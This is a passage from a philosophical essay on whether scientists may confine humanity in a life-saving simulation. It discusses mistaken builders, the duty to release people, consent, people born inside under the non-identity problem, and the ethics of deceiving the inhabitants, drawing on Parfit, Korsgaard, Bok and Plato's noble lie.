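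If Gordon-Solmon and Pummer are right, there is probably no exact survival rate at which building the simulation stops being permissible. There would be a range of rates at which the scientists must build it, a range at which they may but need not, and a range at which they must not. On Frowe's view, the range in which building is optional would be tiny. The comparison with the trolley is imperfect, though. The simulation is easier to justify in one respect, because everyone who enters it gets a better chance of living, whereas the man on the side track gains nothing from the diversion. It is harder to justify in another, because the scientists keep the people they save in vats instead of leaving them free to go home, as the bystander does with the five.

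### Builders who are mistaken

Real builders would not have a table. They would have instruments, and instruments can be wrong. Derek Parfit distinguished several senses of "wrong" for people who act without knowing everything that matters, and The Philosophers' Magazine's *Not Knowing Everything That Matters* explains and criticises the distinction. The three main senses are these:

- An act is wrong in the *fact-relative* sense if it would be wrong in the ordinary sense if the agent knew all the morally relevant facts.
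- It is wrong in the *evidence-relative* sense if it would be wrong if the agent believed what the available evidence gives him decisive reasons to believe, and those beliefs were true.
- It is wrong in the *belief-relative* sense if it would be wrong if the agent's actual beliefs about the facts were true.

A man who snatches a sweet from a baby for fun, not knowing that it is poisoned, acts wrongly in the belief-relative sense, although he in fact saves the baby's life.

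Suppose the builders' instruments indicate that 5% of people would survive outside. The builders test them carefully and find no fault, but they miss something that nobody could reasonably have expected them to notice, and the true figure is 95%. They put a million people in vats. This is wrong in the fact-relative sense but not in either of the others. A second group of builders also believes the outside is lethal, although reports of clean air have been arriving for months and nobody has opened them. What they do is wrong in the evidence-relative sense too. It would be right only if their beliefs were true, which is a weak defence because they could have read the reports.

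The Philosophers' Magazine argues that one sense of "wrong" is not enough, even with qualifying phrases such as "given only what she knew", because a limited set of facts never settles what someone ought to do. For example, whether a promise binds depends partly on whether somebody extracted it by force. Similarly, an instrument reading that shows poisonous air supports building the simulation only if there are no shelters, so builders who have studied only the air have not yet done enough research.

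The careful builders' mistake matters to the inhabitants, whatever we call it. About 950,000 of them would have survived without the vats, and they have lost a life on Earth for nothing. It would be odd to tell them that nothing went wrong because everyone followed the evidence. McMahan points out that even a justified infringement of someone's rights may leave her with a claim to compensation, and people the builders put in vats by mistake surely have at least as strong a claim.

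Even in the evidence-relative sense, it would be wrong for the builders to switch off their sensors once the last person is inside. With no new readings, their evidence would always support the simulation, but when they switch the sensors off they already have good reason to think that the air may improve or that their readings may be mistaken. They have a duty to keep checking because their permission depends on something that can change.

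### The duty to check and to let people go

The U.S. Supreme Court case *O'Connor v. Donaldson* (1975) illustrates how this duty can go wrong in practice. A Florida state hospital had held Kenneth Donaldson as a mental patient for nearly fifteen years, though there was no evidence that he had ever been a danger to himself or anyone else. A halfway house offered to take him in 1963, and a college friend offered four times between 1964 and 1968. The superintendent, J. B. O'Connor, refused every time. He told the halfway house that Donaldson could go only to his parents, who he knew were too old and frail to look after him. At the trial, O'Connor said he had believed that Donaldson could not adjust to life outside, but he couldn't remember why. As soon as he was released, Donaldson found a responsible job in hotel administration.

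The Court held unanimously that a state may not simply confine a harmless person who can survive safely in freedom, alone or with help from willing family or friends. Even if he had been committed for a good reason in 1957, the hospital could not keep holding him once that reason was gone. It also could not hold him just to raise his standard of living. But the Court allowed that a state may "arguably" confine someone to save him from harm, which is the scientists' reason.

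This decision concerned the American Constitution and does not bind the hypothetical scientists, but its reasoning transfers quite well because it depends on what the confinement is for. If the scientists hold people because the air is deadly, they have to release them when the air is no longer deadly, even if life inside is more comfortable. They also have to find out when that happens. O'Connor conceded at trial that he had a duty to determine whether a patient was fit to be considered for release.

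Whether friends outside are willing to help also matters. Simulators might report that a newly woken person would die within a week, and that might be true of someone who is alone and has never used her legs. If people outside would feed her and teach her to walk, the right figure is her chance of surviving with their help. The simulators should help too. Their vats weakened her, so they can hardly cite her weakness as a reason to keep her there while doing nothing about it.

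If the simulators discover a mistake, they have to admit it to the inhabitants. Otherwise the inhabitants won't know that the outside is habitable or that anyone has wronged them, so they can't ask to leave or ask for compensation. An admission would also give them reason to check the next set of readings more carefully.

The simulators don't have to open every vat on the first day that conditions outside seem safe. Waking people too early could kill them, whereas waking them a year late deprives them of a year outside. It is reasonable to take some time to confirm the readings and to send a few volunteers out first. But the delay must have a purpose and a limit, or the simulators will end up like O'Connor, still holding people for a reason they no longer remember.

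### Whether Morpheus should free everyone

The hardest cases are those in which people could barely survive outside. In Vasiliou's example, Morpheus and his friends live on porridge in the ruined world, and the Earth won't recover for 10,000 years. Should they free everyone else from the simulation?

It has considerable merit. The scientists justified the vats by saying that the alternative was death, and Morpheus's survival outside shows that this is no longer always true. If the alternative is now a hard life, the scientists are protecting people from hardship, which is much closer to raising their standard of living. Telling the inhabitants to be patient doesn't help either, because the Earth will take ten thousand years, or 400 generations, to recover, and everyone now inside will die there if they wait.

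But Morpheus has shown only that a few people can survive, and they may be eating most of the edible weeds within walking distance. Releasing a million people might cut the survival rate from 60% to 5%, and his own friends would starve with the rest. If those weeds are repairing the atmosphere, a million hungry people could also delay the recovery.

Even if there were enough porridge for everyone, Morpheus would be taking people out of a life that many of them like and putting them in one he has chosen for them, which is roughly what the scientists did in the other direction. He would need his own lesser-evil justification, and it is hard to see what greater evil he would be preventing. If Vasiliou is right that most of what they value is easier to pursue inside, many of them would want to go back, but they could not if Morpheus had dismantled the machine.

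The objections to freeing everyone seem stronger, but they don't justify keeping everyone in. Suppose a woman has heard about the porridge and still wants to leave. The simulation is not saving her from certain death, and her leaving need not harm the people who stay. Morpheus should tell people what he has found and help as many of those who want to leave as the land can feed. If more want to leave, there is again a lesser-evil case for making some wait, and a lottery would be fairer than letting him pick his friends.

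### Saving people and saving the species

The scientists' rescue is meant to save the people alive now and to make sure there are still human beings in 100,000 years. At the start, the same machine serves both aims.

A different kind of damage could threaten the species without threatening the lives of the people already on the planet. Suppose the air is safe to breathe but makes everyone sterile. The million people on the planet could live out their lives in comfort, but they would be the last humans. If they lived in the simulation, machines could filter the air that reaches their bodies, and they could have children. May the scientists put them in vats against their will so that the species survives?

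In this case, the people whom the scientists harm get nothing they need in return. On McMahan's account, the harm is much harder to justify because the benefit goes to somebody else. It isn't even clear that the scientists save anyone else from harm, because if they do nothing, the victims' great-grandchildren will never exist, and people who never exist can't suffer from it. The scientists are like someone who breaks a person's arm so that somebody who does not yet exist can have a life, rather than to pull that person out of a burning car.

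Someone could reply that extinction is a terrible evil even if it harms nobody in particular, because humans would never discover or enjoy anything again. Perhaps even a great wrong to a million people would be the lesser evil. This is a serious argument, and the victims' objections will not change the minds of people who accept it. But it has to overcome the right not to be used as a means, which is especially strong. Gordon-Solmon and Pummer think killing someone as a means of saving others is much harder to justify than killing him as a side effect. Confinement is less serious than killing, but the same distinction plausibly applies to it. The scientists would be using people as a means of producing descendants, which is uncomfortably close to what the film's machines do when they farm people for energy.

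The argument also has a problem with necessity, because preserving the species requires far fewer than a million people. A small group could have enough children, perhaps with the help of frozen embryos, and the scientists could ask for volunteers. They would have reason to force people only if too few volunteered, and then only as many as they still needed. At most, the aim of preserving the species would justify conscripting a few people, not confining everyone.

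The justification for keeping people inside could also end long before the Earth recovers. If Morpheus and his friends can raise children on porridge, and enough people join them, the species will survive outside the machine. Their colony might fail, which would be some reason to keep a reserve of people inside. But the scientists could no longer tell a woman who wanted to leave that humanity depended on her staying in her vat.

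## Consent, and people born inside

The scientists need a lesser-evil justification only for people who have not agreed to live in the vats. Some people would volunteer, but others would refuse or be asleep when the air failed, and nearly everyone who ever lives in the simulation will be born there.

*Actual consent* is a person's own agreement, given freely and with an understanding of what she is agreeing to. *Presumed consent* is a guess about what a particular person would say, made because nobody can ask her in time. *Hypothetical consent* is what a reasonable and well-informed person would agree to, whether or not anybody could have asked. If a woman wakes up and objects, the guess about her was wrong, but her objection doesn't refute a claim about reasonable people in general. Hypothetical consent is therefore a poor substitute for the other two. To say that any reasonable person would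 enter the simulation is to say that it is a good offer, which people are still entitled to refuse.

### Volunteers and refusers

A reader of the AskPhilosophers website asked whether it would be acceptable to move permanently into a Matrix-like world. Nahmias (2015) replied that there would be nothing wrong with it if the person was not betraying her obligations to others or to herself. Whether someone meets this condition might depend on whether others, such as family or friends, rely on her. If a whole population were being rescued, these obligations would keep few people outside, because their families would be going in too, though a nurse whose patient refused to enter might still have to stay.

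A person can consent to something even when the alternative is death. A patient who agrees to an operation because she would otherwise die does consent to it, since the surgeon isn't the one threatening her. The scientists are in the surgeon's position as long as they didn't ruin the air themselves and don't take advantage of the emergency. They would be taking advantage of it if they admitted only people who promised them thirty years of work, as a boat owner would if he haggled with a drowning man.

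A volunteer also consents only for herself, not for her great-grandchildren, and it is doubtful whether she can agree at thirty never to change her mind.

Some people would rather die on Earth than live in a vat. Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher of law, distinguished two kinds of paternalism that bear on how the scientists may treat them. *Hard* paternalism overrides the choice of a competent adult who knows what she is doing. *Soft* paternalism restrains only people who cannot choose for themselves or whose choice isn't really voluntary, such as small children and people who are delirious or badly mistaken about the facts. It also allows a short delay to find out whether a choice is voluntary. Feinberg accepted the soft kind and rejected the hard kind. The usual example is John Stuart Mill's, in which a man is about to step onto a bridge, apparently without knowing that it is unsafe.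 A passer-by may grab him, but on Feinberg's view has to let go if the man turns out to know about the danger and wants to cross anyway.

If a woman refuses the vat because a neighbour told her the poisoned air was a hoax, the scientists may hold her long enough to show her the instruments. If she still wants to stay outside after reading them, they must let her. Medicine follows much the same rule. A competent adult may refuse a blood transfusion that would save her life, and her doctor may not give it to her once she passes out.

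If a woman refuses to be connected, the scientists have good reason to repeat the offer for as long as she can still breathe, because death is final. But they can't justify connecting her anyway and asking again in a year on the grounds that a person in a vat can still change her mind. The same reasoning would allow doctors to treat every patient who refuses lifesaving care. Her refusal applies only to herself. If she has a six-year-old son, the scientists may save him over her objection, as courts often let doctors give blood to children whose parents refuse it for them.

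### People nobody can ask in time

The ozone layer might fail so quickly that the scientists have one night to connect a million sleeping people. The closest model is emergency medicine. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient without her consent if waiting would endanger her, nobody with authority to speak for her is available, and the surgeon knows of no earlier refusal.

If a tenth of the population would have refused, 100,000 people will wake up in a world they never wanted to enter. Connecting everyone is still the right policy, because the scientists cannot tell who those people are. Wrongly leaving someone to die is also a much worse mistake than wrongly rescuing someone, since the scientists can undo only the second, by letting the person out.

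This defence applies only during the emergency. A surgeon may do what cannot wait, but must ask the patient about the rest once she can answer. Even if she needs a ventilator for the rest of her life, she can have it switched off. People in the simulation are awake there, so the simulators could ask them within hours. Presumed consent can therefore justify connecting people, but not keeping them connected for forty years without asking. Simulators who hid the simulation couldn't ask, and agreement from people they had misinformed might not count.

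### The billion who were never asked

If the population stays at a million and people live to 75, about 13,300 babies are born every year, or 1.3 billion over the simulation's 4,000 generations. These people, whom the scientists could not ask for consent, will outnumber those they could have asked at the start by about 1,300 to one.

Presumed consent does not cover people born inside the simulation, because a child not yet conceived has no wishes to guess at, whereas an unconscious patient has opinions that her friends can report. Nobody outside the simulation consents to being born either. The question is whether the builders wrong the child by arranging for her to be born in a vat.

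There is a well-known argument that they do not. It rests on the *non-identity problem*, which Parfit (1984) set out in *Reasons and Persons*. Applied to the simulation, it goes like this:

1. A woman is born inside in the simulation's 300th year, and her life is worth living.
2. She grew from one particular egg and one particular sperm. If her parents had conceived a child a few months later, they would have had a different child.
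3. If the scientists had not built the simulation, her parents would never have existed, and so neither would she.
4. It would not have been better for her never to have existed.
5. An act wrongs a person only if it is worse for her than the alternative.
6. So the scientists did not wrong her by building the simulation.

This applies to choices between policies as well as to the choice of whether to build. Different policies lead people to marry different partners and conceive at different times, and the effects spread over time. Parfit thinks it plausible that three centuries after a community chooses between two policies, nobody living there would have been born under both. He asks how many of us could truly say we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and cars.

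The argument excuses far too much. The builders might pass over a good machine for a slightly cheaper one that develops a fault after five centuries and kills everybody at the age of forty. By then, everyone it kills will owe their existence to that choice. If the argument works, none of them has a complaint, and the builders could be as careless as they liked about everyone born after the first few centuries.

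### What the builders could have done instead

The philosopher David Boonin accepts conclusions of this kind. Parfit (2017) reports in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* that Boonin compares these choices with failing to give a small sum that would save a distant child. Most people think it would be better to give the money, but that it isn't wrong to keep it. The comparison does little to defend the builders of the cheap machine, because they are installing the fault themselves, rather than failing to rescue people from somebody else's.

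Parfit thinks the builders' alternatives matter. He contrasts two women, Sarah and Clare. Any child Sarah has will have a life well worth living but will die at forty. Clare will have a child like that if she conceives now, but if she waits two months she will have a different child, who will live to eighty. Most people think that Sarah does nothing wrong by having a child and that Clare should wait. Both women would treat their actual children in the same way, so Parfit concludes that neither the children's rights nor harm done to them can explain the difference. In his view, Clare acts wrongly if she doesn't wait, because she could easily have a better-off child instead.

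Parents inside the simulation are in Sarah's position for almost all of the 100,000 years, because every child they could have would be born in a vat. A couple could choose to wait and have their child on Earth only at the end. Builders are also like Sarah if their only alternative to the simulation is extinction, but they are like Clare if they choose the cheap machine to save a little money.

This seems right as a guide to what the builders should do. But the people who die at forty would surely want to say that the builders wronged *them*, and Parfit's account leaves that out. On his account, the builders' mistake was to create these people instead of others who would have lived longer.

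The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes an argument that comes closer to giving people born inside a complaint of their own. Before the builders choose a machine, any particular person has only a tiny chance of being born, whichever one they choose. If that chance is one in a trillion, and she would live forty years with the cheap machine or eighty with the good one, her expected length of life is forty trillionths of a year with the first and eighty trillionths with the second. Choosing the cheap machine therefore gave her worse prospects. The argument gives her no complaint about the decision to build a simulation, because without one she would have had practically no chance of being born. She may still find it strange to feel wronged by losing such a small chance of a longer life, when she knows that the good machine would almost certainly have produced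 somebody else.

### Rights and harm in a life worth living

Other philosophers reject the fifth step of the argument and hold that an act can wrong someone without making her worse off. Gregory Kavka imagined a couple who accept $50,000 to conceive a child and hand him over at birth as a slave. The child has a life worth living and would not otherwise have existed, but the couple's act is outrageous. On one view, this is because everyone has a right not to be a slave, however good his life is in other ways. In James Woodward's example, an airline agent refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race, and the plane crashes, killing everyone on board. The agent's refusal saves the man's life but still violates his rights.

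In *Wrongful Life*, Archard (2004) applies this idea to birth. He argues that we violate someone's right if we knowingly and avoidably put her in a situation where she cannot enjoy it, including by bringing her into existence there.

Parfit objects that a person who is glad to be alive may in effect have waived the right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares her to an unconscious patient who needs heart surgery, for whom we assume consent. David Velleman replies that a child does not waive her birthright by being glad she was born. I think most readers would find the waiver more believable for a person in a vat than for a slave, because the vat keeps her alive, whereas a slave could live without an owner.

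Appealing to rights can also lead us to blame the wrong people. If a couple are slaves with no means of escape, any child they have will be a slave too, yet it seems harsh to say they wrong the child by having him. Parents inside the simulation are in a similar position, since they didn't build it and cannot take their children anywhere else. If their child has a complaint about her confinement, it is against whoever controls the vats.

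Seana Shiffrin, whose work is the basis for the example of the two broken arms in the previous section, argues that an act can harm someone without making her worse off overall. If somebody drops a gold bar from the sky as a present for you and it hits you on the head, he has harmed you, even if you are now so rich that you are glad it happened. Such harm is much easier to justify if it rescues someone than if it only brings her a benefit she didn't ask for.

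Connecting the first million people was a rescue because they were in danger. A child who hasn't been conceived is in no danger, so creating her in a vat cannot be a rescue. Once she exists, the vat protects her from an outside world that would kill her, but she needs that protection only because somebody decided to create her there. The scientists' best argument, that they are rescuing people, therefore applies to about one in 1,300 of the people who will live in their simulation.

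However, Shiffrin's account implies that ordinary parents harm their children too, because every life includes pain and ends in death. Most people don't think this makes having children wrong. A critic who objects only to the simulation would have to show that life there is worse in some way that matters. Steinbock and McClamrock (1994), in *When is Birth Unfair to the Child?*, suggest looking instead at parents' responsibilities towards children born in very bad conditions. Steinbock later proposed that a child should have at least a reasonable promise of the things that make human lives good, such as pleasure, learning and relationships. A shared simulation easily meets this minimum, but a solitary one without real relationships might not.

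Unnecessary suffering would still count against the builders. Pummer (2024), in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, argues that the suffering in a life gives us a reason not to create it, which can make creating it wrong, while the happiness in it can only help make creating it permissible. On this view, the builders would have to justify the suffering of each person who gets cancer because they included the disease in the simulation, even if that person would not otherwise have been born.

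### Generation ships

A generation ship is an imagined spacecraft whose voyage takes so long that the people who arrive are distant descendants of the people who left. The philosopher Neil Levy discusses the children born on such a ship in *Would it be immoral to send out a generation starship?* (Aeon, 2016). They could become cooks, gardeners, engineers or pilots, but only if training places were available. They could not join a religious community or choose to work part-time. Levy compares them with children of the Amish, a Christian group whose way of life also limits its children's choices. Unlike people on the ship, Amish adults can leave, and some do.

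Every parent gives a child some chances and removes others. A blog reply, *Is Travel to Another Star an Immoral Enterprise?* (2016), points out that children who crossed the ocean to America had little say in the voyage either. The blogger juliet (2017), writing about a panel discussion of children born on the moon, asks why having children who are stuck on Earth is not equally immoral.

These replies show that narrowing a child's options isn't wrong in itself, but how much one narrows them, and why, may still matter. The migrants' children could at least move to the next town when they grew up. In *Worldship Ethics*, Schwartz (2018) takes a position between Levy and his critics, arguing that nobody should launch such a ship unless the people born on it will have a range of freedoms, including freedom in education, work and reproduction. Otherwise, he argues, the mission risks exploiting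 them.

The comparison with the simulation fails in three ways. People who board a ship usually leave a habitable planet where they could have raised children, so they are more like Clare than Sarah. Levy allows that ships might become necessary for the survival of the species, which would bring the cases closer. A ship also needs a crew, whereas Vasiliou's machine maintains itself, so people inside can be monks or work part-time without endangering anyone. Finally, the simulation lasts much longer. In Kim Stanley Robinson's novel *Aurora*, discussed in the Prindle Institute's *Kim Stanley Robinson’s Aurora and Intergenerational Responsibility*, a character complains that people have lived on her ship like caged rats for seven generations, while the scientists are planning for more than five hundred times as many.

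Schwartz's worry about reproduction does carry over, because the plan requires people to keep having children even though the machine doesn't need workers. If each generation were 5% smaller than the last, a million people would dwindle to fewer than a thousand in about 135 generations, or 3,400 years, with most of the 100,000 years still to go. Simulators who cared about the species would be tempted to interfere, perhaps by making contraceptives fail. If they did, they would be using the people inside for a project those people had never agreed to.

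### The right to leave

The non-identity problem applies only to what happens before a person is conceived. If a woman of thirty asks to leave and the simulators refuse, they are confining someone who already exists, and she can say in the ordinary sense that she would be better off, or at least freer, if they let her go. Even if everything the builders did before her birth was permissible, they need a separate justification for confining her now.

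When the outside is deadly, a person who asks to leave might want the simulators to disconnect her even though she will die. A competent adult can make that choice for the same reason that she can have a ventilator switched off. The simulators should first check, as soft paternalism allows, that she isn't acting on passing despair or a mistake about the air outside. If she isn't, they should respect her decision.

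More often, people who want to leave will want to live somewhere else. Besides a switch that opens the vat, they need to know that there is an outside and what it is like. They also need air and food when they get there, help in learning to use their legs, and preferably a chance to visit before they decide. The simulators could provide some of this by building a sealed outpost. An outpost with 500 places, where each person stayed for a year, could take fewer than one in 25 of the 13,300 people born each year. The rest would have to wait, perhaps for ever, and could fairly ask why the simulators hadn't built a bigger one.

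A person born inside must also be able to leave without losing everyone she knows. Her parents, children and friends are all in the simulation, so an exit that lets her reconnect for visits, and return for good if she dislikes life outside, is far better than one she can use only once.

Staying in the simulation does not show that a person has consented to it if the only way out leads to poisonous air. In *Of the Original Contract* (1748), David Hume made a similar argument against the claim that citizens consent to their government by not emigrating. He compared them to a man who was carried onto a ship while asleep. The man does not freely accept the captain's authority by staying on board when he could leave only by jumping into the sea and drowning.

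Staying would be stronger evidence of consent if people had a habitable outpost to go to and a way back. A woman who spends a year outside, thinks it over and returns has accepted life in the simulation from then on, though not her first eighteen years there. But children outside do not consent to their upbringing either. Adults owe them a decent childhood and the freedom to leave at the end of it. The simulators can offer the same to people born inside, provided they ask each child who comes of age whether she wants to leave, without waiting for her to raise it, and keep asking, because a woman who is happy to stay at eighteen may feel differently at fifty.

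## Whether the inhabitants may be deceived

Simulators can't ask an eighteen-year-old woman whether she wants to leave the simulation unless she knows she is in one. In Vasiliou's version with the goggles, she knows, and the vats protect her just as well. Simulators can therefore protect people this way without deceiving them, and those who deceive them need a further reason.

Deceiving the inhabitants requires a good reason. In the version of his essay published by Warner Bros., Vasiliou says that deliberately keeping people in the dark diminishes their authority and the respect shown to them. He adds that many people want to know the truth, or think they have a right to it, even if it is terrible.

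### Building, keeping quiet and lying

Simulators who build a convincing world can tell its inhabitants what it is, say nothing about it, or claim that it is the only world there is.

The philosopher Sissela Bok defines a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes in order to deceive somebody. By this definition, building the world is not a lie, because a simulated sunrise isn't a statement. But *Sissela Bok on lying and moral choice in private and public life*, an essay on her work, points out that there are many ways to deceive without lying. Suppose the builders bury fossils in the simulated rock. In a world with goggles, the fossils are scenery, or a lesson about the real Earth, but in a world without goggles, geologists will conclude from them that the ground is very old. If the builders put the fossils there to produce that conclusion, they have deceived the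 geologists.

Silence is harder to judge. Christine Korsgaard (1986), in *The Right to Lie*, discusses a caller who asks where your friend is without saying why. You assume there is a family emergency or something similar. If the caller knows you are assuming this, and relies on it because he thinks you would otherwise refuse to answer, Korsgaard is prepared to say that he deceives you, although he has said nothing false.

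Simulators who keep quiet also rely on an assumption, since people take the world they grow up in to be the only one. Someone who has never thought she might be floating in a vat won't ask about it. If the simulators count on this to avoid trouble, they are deceiving her much as the caller deceives you. They couldn't defend themselves by saying she never asked, any more than a surgeon could who left a patient dependent on a machine in the next room without telling her.

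Silence is also likely to lead to outright lies. Sooner or later a physicist inside will notice something odd. To protect the secret, the simulators might have to alter her results, or persuade her colleagues that she is careless. She would then lose her reputation because she had reasoned well.

### The argument from unbearable truth

Simulators who deceive people will probably say that the truth would be too much for them. In full, the argument is:

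1. If the inhabitants learned that their bodies were in vats on a dead planet, many would be miserable, and some would kill themselves or damage the simulation.
2. Telling them early, gradually or with plenty of help would not prevent this.
3. The simulators can keep the secret for as long as they need to.
4. Preventing the misery matters more than people's claim to know the truth about their own lives.
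5. So the simulators may deceive them.

The first premise gets some of its appeal from confusing the experience of floating in a vat with the knowledge that one is in a vat. The torture Vasiliou had in mind is the experience, which the simulated world removes. The inhabitants could know about the vat without experiencing it, just as people know about their livers without feeling them.

People might still find the knowledge dreadful. Vasiliou expects children who learn about the vats at school to take it calmly, but this is a guess. Some children are very upset to learn that everyone dies, though they usually get over it. The worst case would be a man who learned at fifty that everyone in charge had misled him all his life. An honest upbringing would have spared him his distress about the deception and probably much of his distress about the vat. Simulators who use people like him to justify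 deception are citing a danger that they created. They might be right to break the news to him slowly, but they should tell his grandchildren at school.

The second premise conflicts with the goggles. To defend it, the simulators would have to show that the school lesson had failed, which they can't do unless they have tried it.

The third is very optimistic over 100,000 years. If the inhabitants have only a one in a thousand chance of discovering the truth in each generation, the chance that the secret lasts for 4,000 generations is 0.999^4,000, which is less than 2%. Even if it does last, the machine will wake everybody at the end. The last generation will then have to learn to walk, find water and grow food on a strange planet, in the same week that they discover their own world was simulated. If the aim is for the species to return to Earth, secrecy seems a poor choice, because with the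 goggles they could have spent years preparing.

### Lying to people for their own good

The fourth premise weighs misery against a claim to the truth, so its plausibility depends on what kind of claim that is. Korsgaard, in *What's Wrong With Lying?*, approaches the question through *paternalistic lies*, which are told for the good of the person deceived. She chooses them because they involve no malice or third party, so if lying is wrong in itself, it should be wrong here.

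Korsgaard finds one objection to such lies unstable. The objection is that they usually do more harm than good, because people know best what is good for them and a liar who decides for them will tend to decide badly. But if what is good for people is a matter of fact, there should be experts on it, and there is no reason to expect everyone to be the expert on herself. The scientists would be fairly convincing experts, since they have seen the vats and could count the suicides. The people they are deceiving don't know their world is simulated, so they can't have an opinion about whether living in it is good for them.

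The other view, which Korsgaard takes from Kant, is that people have a right to decide what is good for them because it is their life, whether or not they decide well. She compares this to voting. If I steal your registration card and vote for the candidate you would have chosen, I have still wronged you. On this view, it would not be enough for the simulators to show that most people, if asked, would have preferred not to know.

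She also offers a test of which view someone really holds. If a political scientist proved that a panel of experts would choose better rulers than the voters do, and you hoped he had made a mistake, then your support for the vote never rested on the voters' wisdom. To apply the test to the simulation, suppose the scientists ran an honest version and a deceptive one side by side, and people in the deceptive one were slightly happier in every generation. Readers who hope for an error in the data care about something besides happiness.

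On the Kantian view, lying and force are wrong for the same reason: both take a decision away from the person entitled to make it. A paternalistic lie is therefore justified only where force would be. As with soft paternalism, this mostly limits such lies to small children and adults who cannot use their own reason. Apart from protecting them from physical harm, the best reason to lie to them is to develop or restore their ability to decide for themselves. Korsgaard observes that people often lie to someone who is merely upset, though they would never consider using force on her. Simulators who lied to a healthy adult to spare her a shock would be making the same mistake.

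The hardest objection is that learning the truth might kill some people. Korsgaard retells a story she heard about a doctor who told a patient that he was probably going to die. The patient went home and killed himself, and the doctor resolved never to tell anyone such a thing again. Korsgaard thinks the doctor drew the wrong lesson. The patient may have preferred a quick death to a lingering one, and disagreeing with his choice did not show that he was unfit to make it. But Korsgaard allows that he may have acted in a moment of insane despair.

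About 13,300 people are born each year, so if one young person in a hundred killed herself after the lesson about the vats, about 133 would die every year. It would be callous to reply that they had a right to know. The simulators should move the lesson to a later age, change how they give it, and watch over people afterwards. They could justify some delay on Korsgaard's own terms, since the pupils are children.

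If none of that helped, the strict view would become very hard to accept. Korsgaard allows exceptions to it. In her discussion of Kant's murderer, who comes to the door to ask where his victim is hiding, she argues that you may lie to him because he is already trying to use your honesty as a tool. The scientists can't use that defence, because the inhabitants haven't tried to trick anybody. But she also thinks that Kant's ideal of treating people as ends gives implausible answers when nature is hostile, as it is on a dead planet. She suggests that in such conditions the ideal becomes a goal to work towards. That would allow simulators to postpone telling the truth, but only while they kept looking for a safer way to tell it.

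In discussing the murderer, she says that a deceiver puts himself in a morally unprotected position, so it is permissible to lie to him to counter his deception. An inhabitant who discovered the secret could therefore lie to the simulators about how much she knew, and they would have little ground for complaint.

### Whether the simulators could defend it in public

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kant thought that a policy affecting other people's rights is wrong if it is incompatible with publicity. Bok proposed her own test, and *Test to Determine Whether One Should Lie*, a university handout, quotes a version of it for counsellors. Under this version, they should first ask whether there is a truthful alternative, since a lie is a last resort, and then set out the moral arguments on each side. Finally, they should ask how the public would react if it knew they had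 lied in these circumstances.

The school lesson is a truthful alternative, so the scientists fail at the first step unless they can show that it doesn't work. The last step is more complicated because it depends on who the public is. Suppose that everyone who enters the simulation votes, after a long debate, to keep the secret from their descendants. The policy would be fully public among the voters, but the descendants it deceives wouldn't hear of it for as long as it succeeded.

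If the test is to protect the people whom the simulators would deceive, the public has to include them. The simulators could draw a hundred people by lot in each generation, show them the vats, and ask whether to tell everybody else. A vote for secrecy would be better evidence than a guess, though a hundred people would still be deciding for a million. If the hundred voted for disclosure, the simulators would have to accept the result, even if they had hoped for secrecy, and not wipe those people's memories and draw another hundred.

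### Plato's noble lie and Silcox's defence

The most famous defence of deceiving a whole society is the noble lie in Book III of Plato's *Republic*, which Socrates proposes to hold his ideal city together. The citizens are to believe that the earth is their mother and that a god mixed gold into the souls of those fit to rule, silver into their helpers', and iron or bronze into everyone else's. They are also to believe that their upbringing was a kind of dream, and that they were really underground all the while, being formed. This is nearly the reverse of the simulators' lie, since the upbringing that Plato's citizens are told they dreamed was real.

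Socrates doubts that the first generation will believe any of it, but his companion Glaucon suggests that their children and later generations might. A lying simulator would have the same opportunity, because people who remember the Earth would recognize the lie, while their grandchildren would believe what they were told.

Plato's noble lie is supposed to make citizens care for the city and for one another. A lie about the simulation could perhaps do something similar, but so would the true story that the inhabitants are survivors of a disaster, living in a shelter their ancestors built, and that their descendants will go home. Plato's lie also persuades people to accept their place in the city, and simulators who told the inhabitants that there was nowhere else to go would be protecting their own position too.

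Mark Silcox's *A Defense of Simulated Experience* (2019) compares its position to Plato's and applies it to modern government. According to Van de Mosselaer and Gualeni's *Old Lies, New Media* (2019), Silcox disagrees with writers who think simulated experiences have social value only if people can tell them from real ones. He thinks people should be ready to give up some of their ability to tell the difference for the sake of great political goods.

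Silcox's main proposal is *quasi-respectful paternalism*, under which a government interferes with people's choices to protect them from their own irrationality, while giving them the experience of being respected. His example, described in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of the book, *A Defense of Simulated Experience*, is taxation. Taxpayers feel robbed if they believe what he regards as an irrational myth, that people own property before there is any government. He suggests compensating them with simulated experiences of status and recognition. He thinks departing a little from strict honesty may be excusable if the government does so "systematically and with a benevolent purpose in mind".

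Scientists who hid the simulation would meet both of those conditions. They would be extremely systematic, and their purpose would be to save the species. But they would be departing a long way from honesty. A taxpayer who accepts some flattery still knows that the government takes his money, and he can vote against it, whereas people who don't know about the vats can't object to how the scientists run them.

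A particular danger in a simulation is that the simulators could pretend to respect the inhabitants' choices. They could let people elect a parliament, hold debates and vote on how long the stay should last, and then ignore the result. The voters would feel respected, but on Korsgaard's view the simulators would be adding an insult to the original lie by asking for a decision they meant to disregard. In their review, Van de Mosselaer and Gualeni find the proposal worryingly paternalistic and illiberal, and the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews warns that governments might misuse such noble aims for social control.

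Silcox's case is stronger where people know roughly what is going on. A patient may enjoy a simulated beach during a painful treatment and half forget that she is in a hospital. She gives up a little awareness of reality for this benefit, but she arranged the simulation herself and it will end within hours.

### What dementia care can show

Some people already live in partly artificial surroundings for their own protection. In dementia villages, such as De Hogeweyk in the Netherlands, people with severe dementia live in shared houses around streets and squares, with a supermarket and a café, inside a perimeter that keeps them from wandering off. Some care homes, notably in Germany, have put up imitation bus stops where a resident who is anxious to get home can sit and wait until she feels calmer or a staff member invites her in for coffee.

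The same distinction between building and lying applies here. A village supermarket may be there for the residents' benefit, but someone who goes in for biscuits comes out with biscuits. No bus ever comes to the bus stop, yet whoever put up the sign meant the woman waiting there to believe that one was coming. That is an attempt to deceive her, but by Bok's definition it is not a lie, because nobody has told her anything false. If she asks a nurse when the bus is due and the nurse says ten minutes, the nurse is both deceiving her and lying to her.

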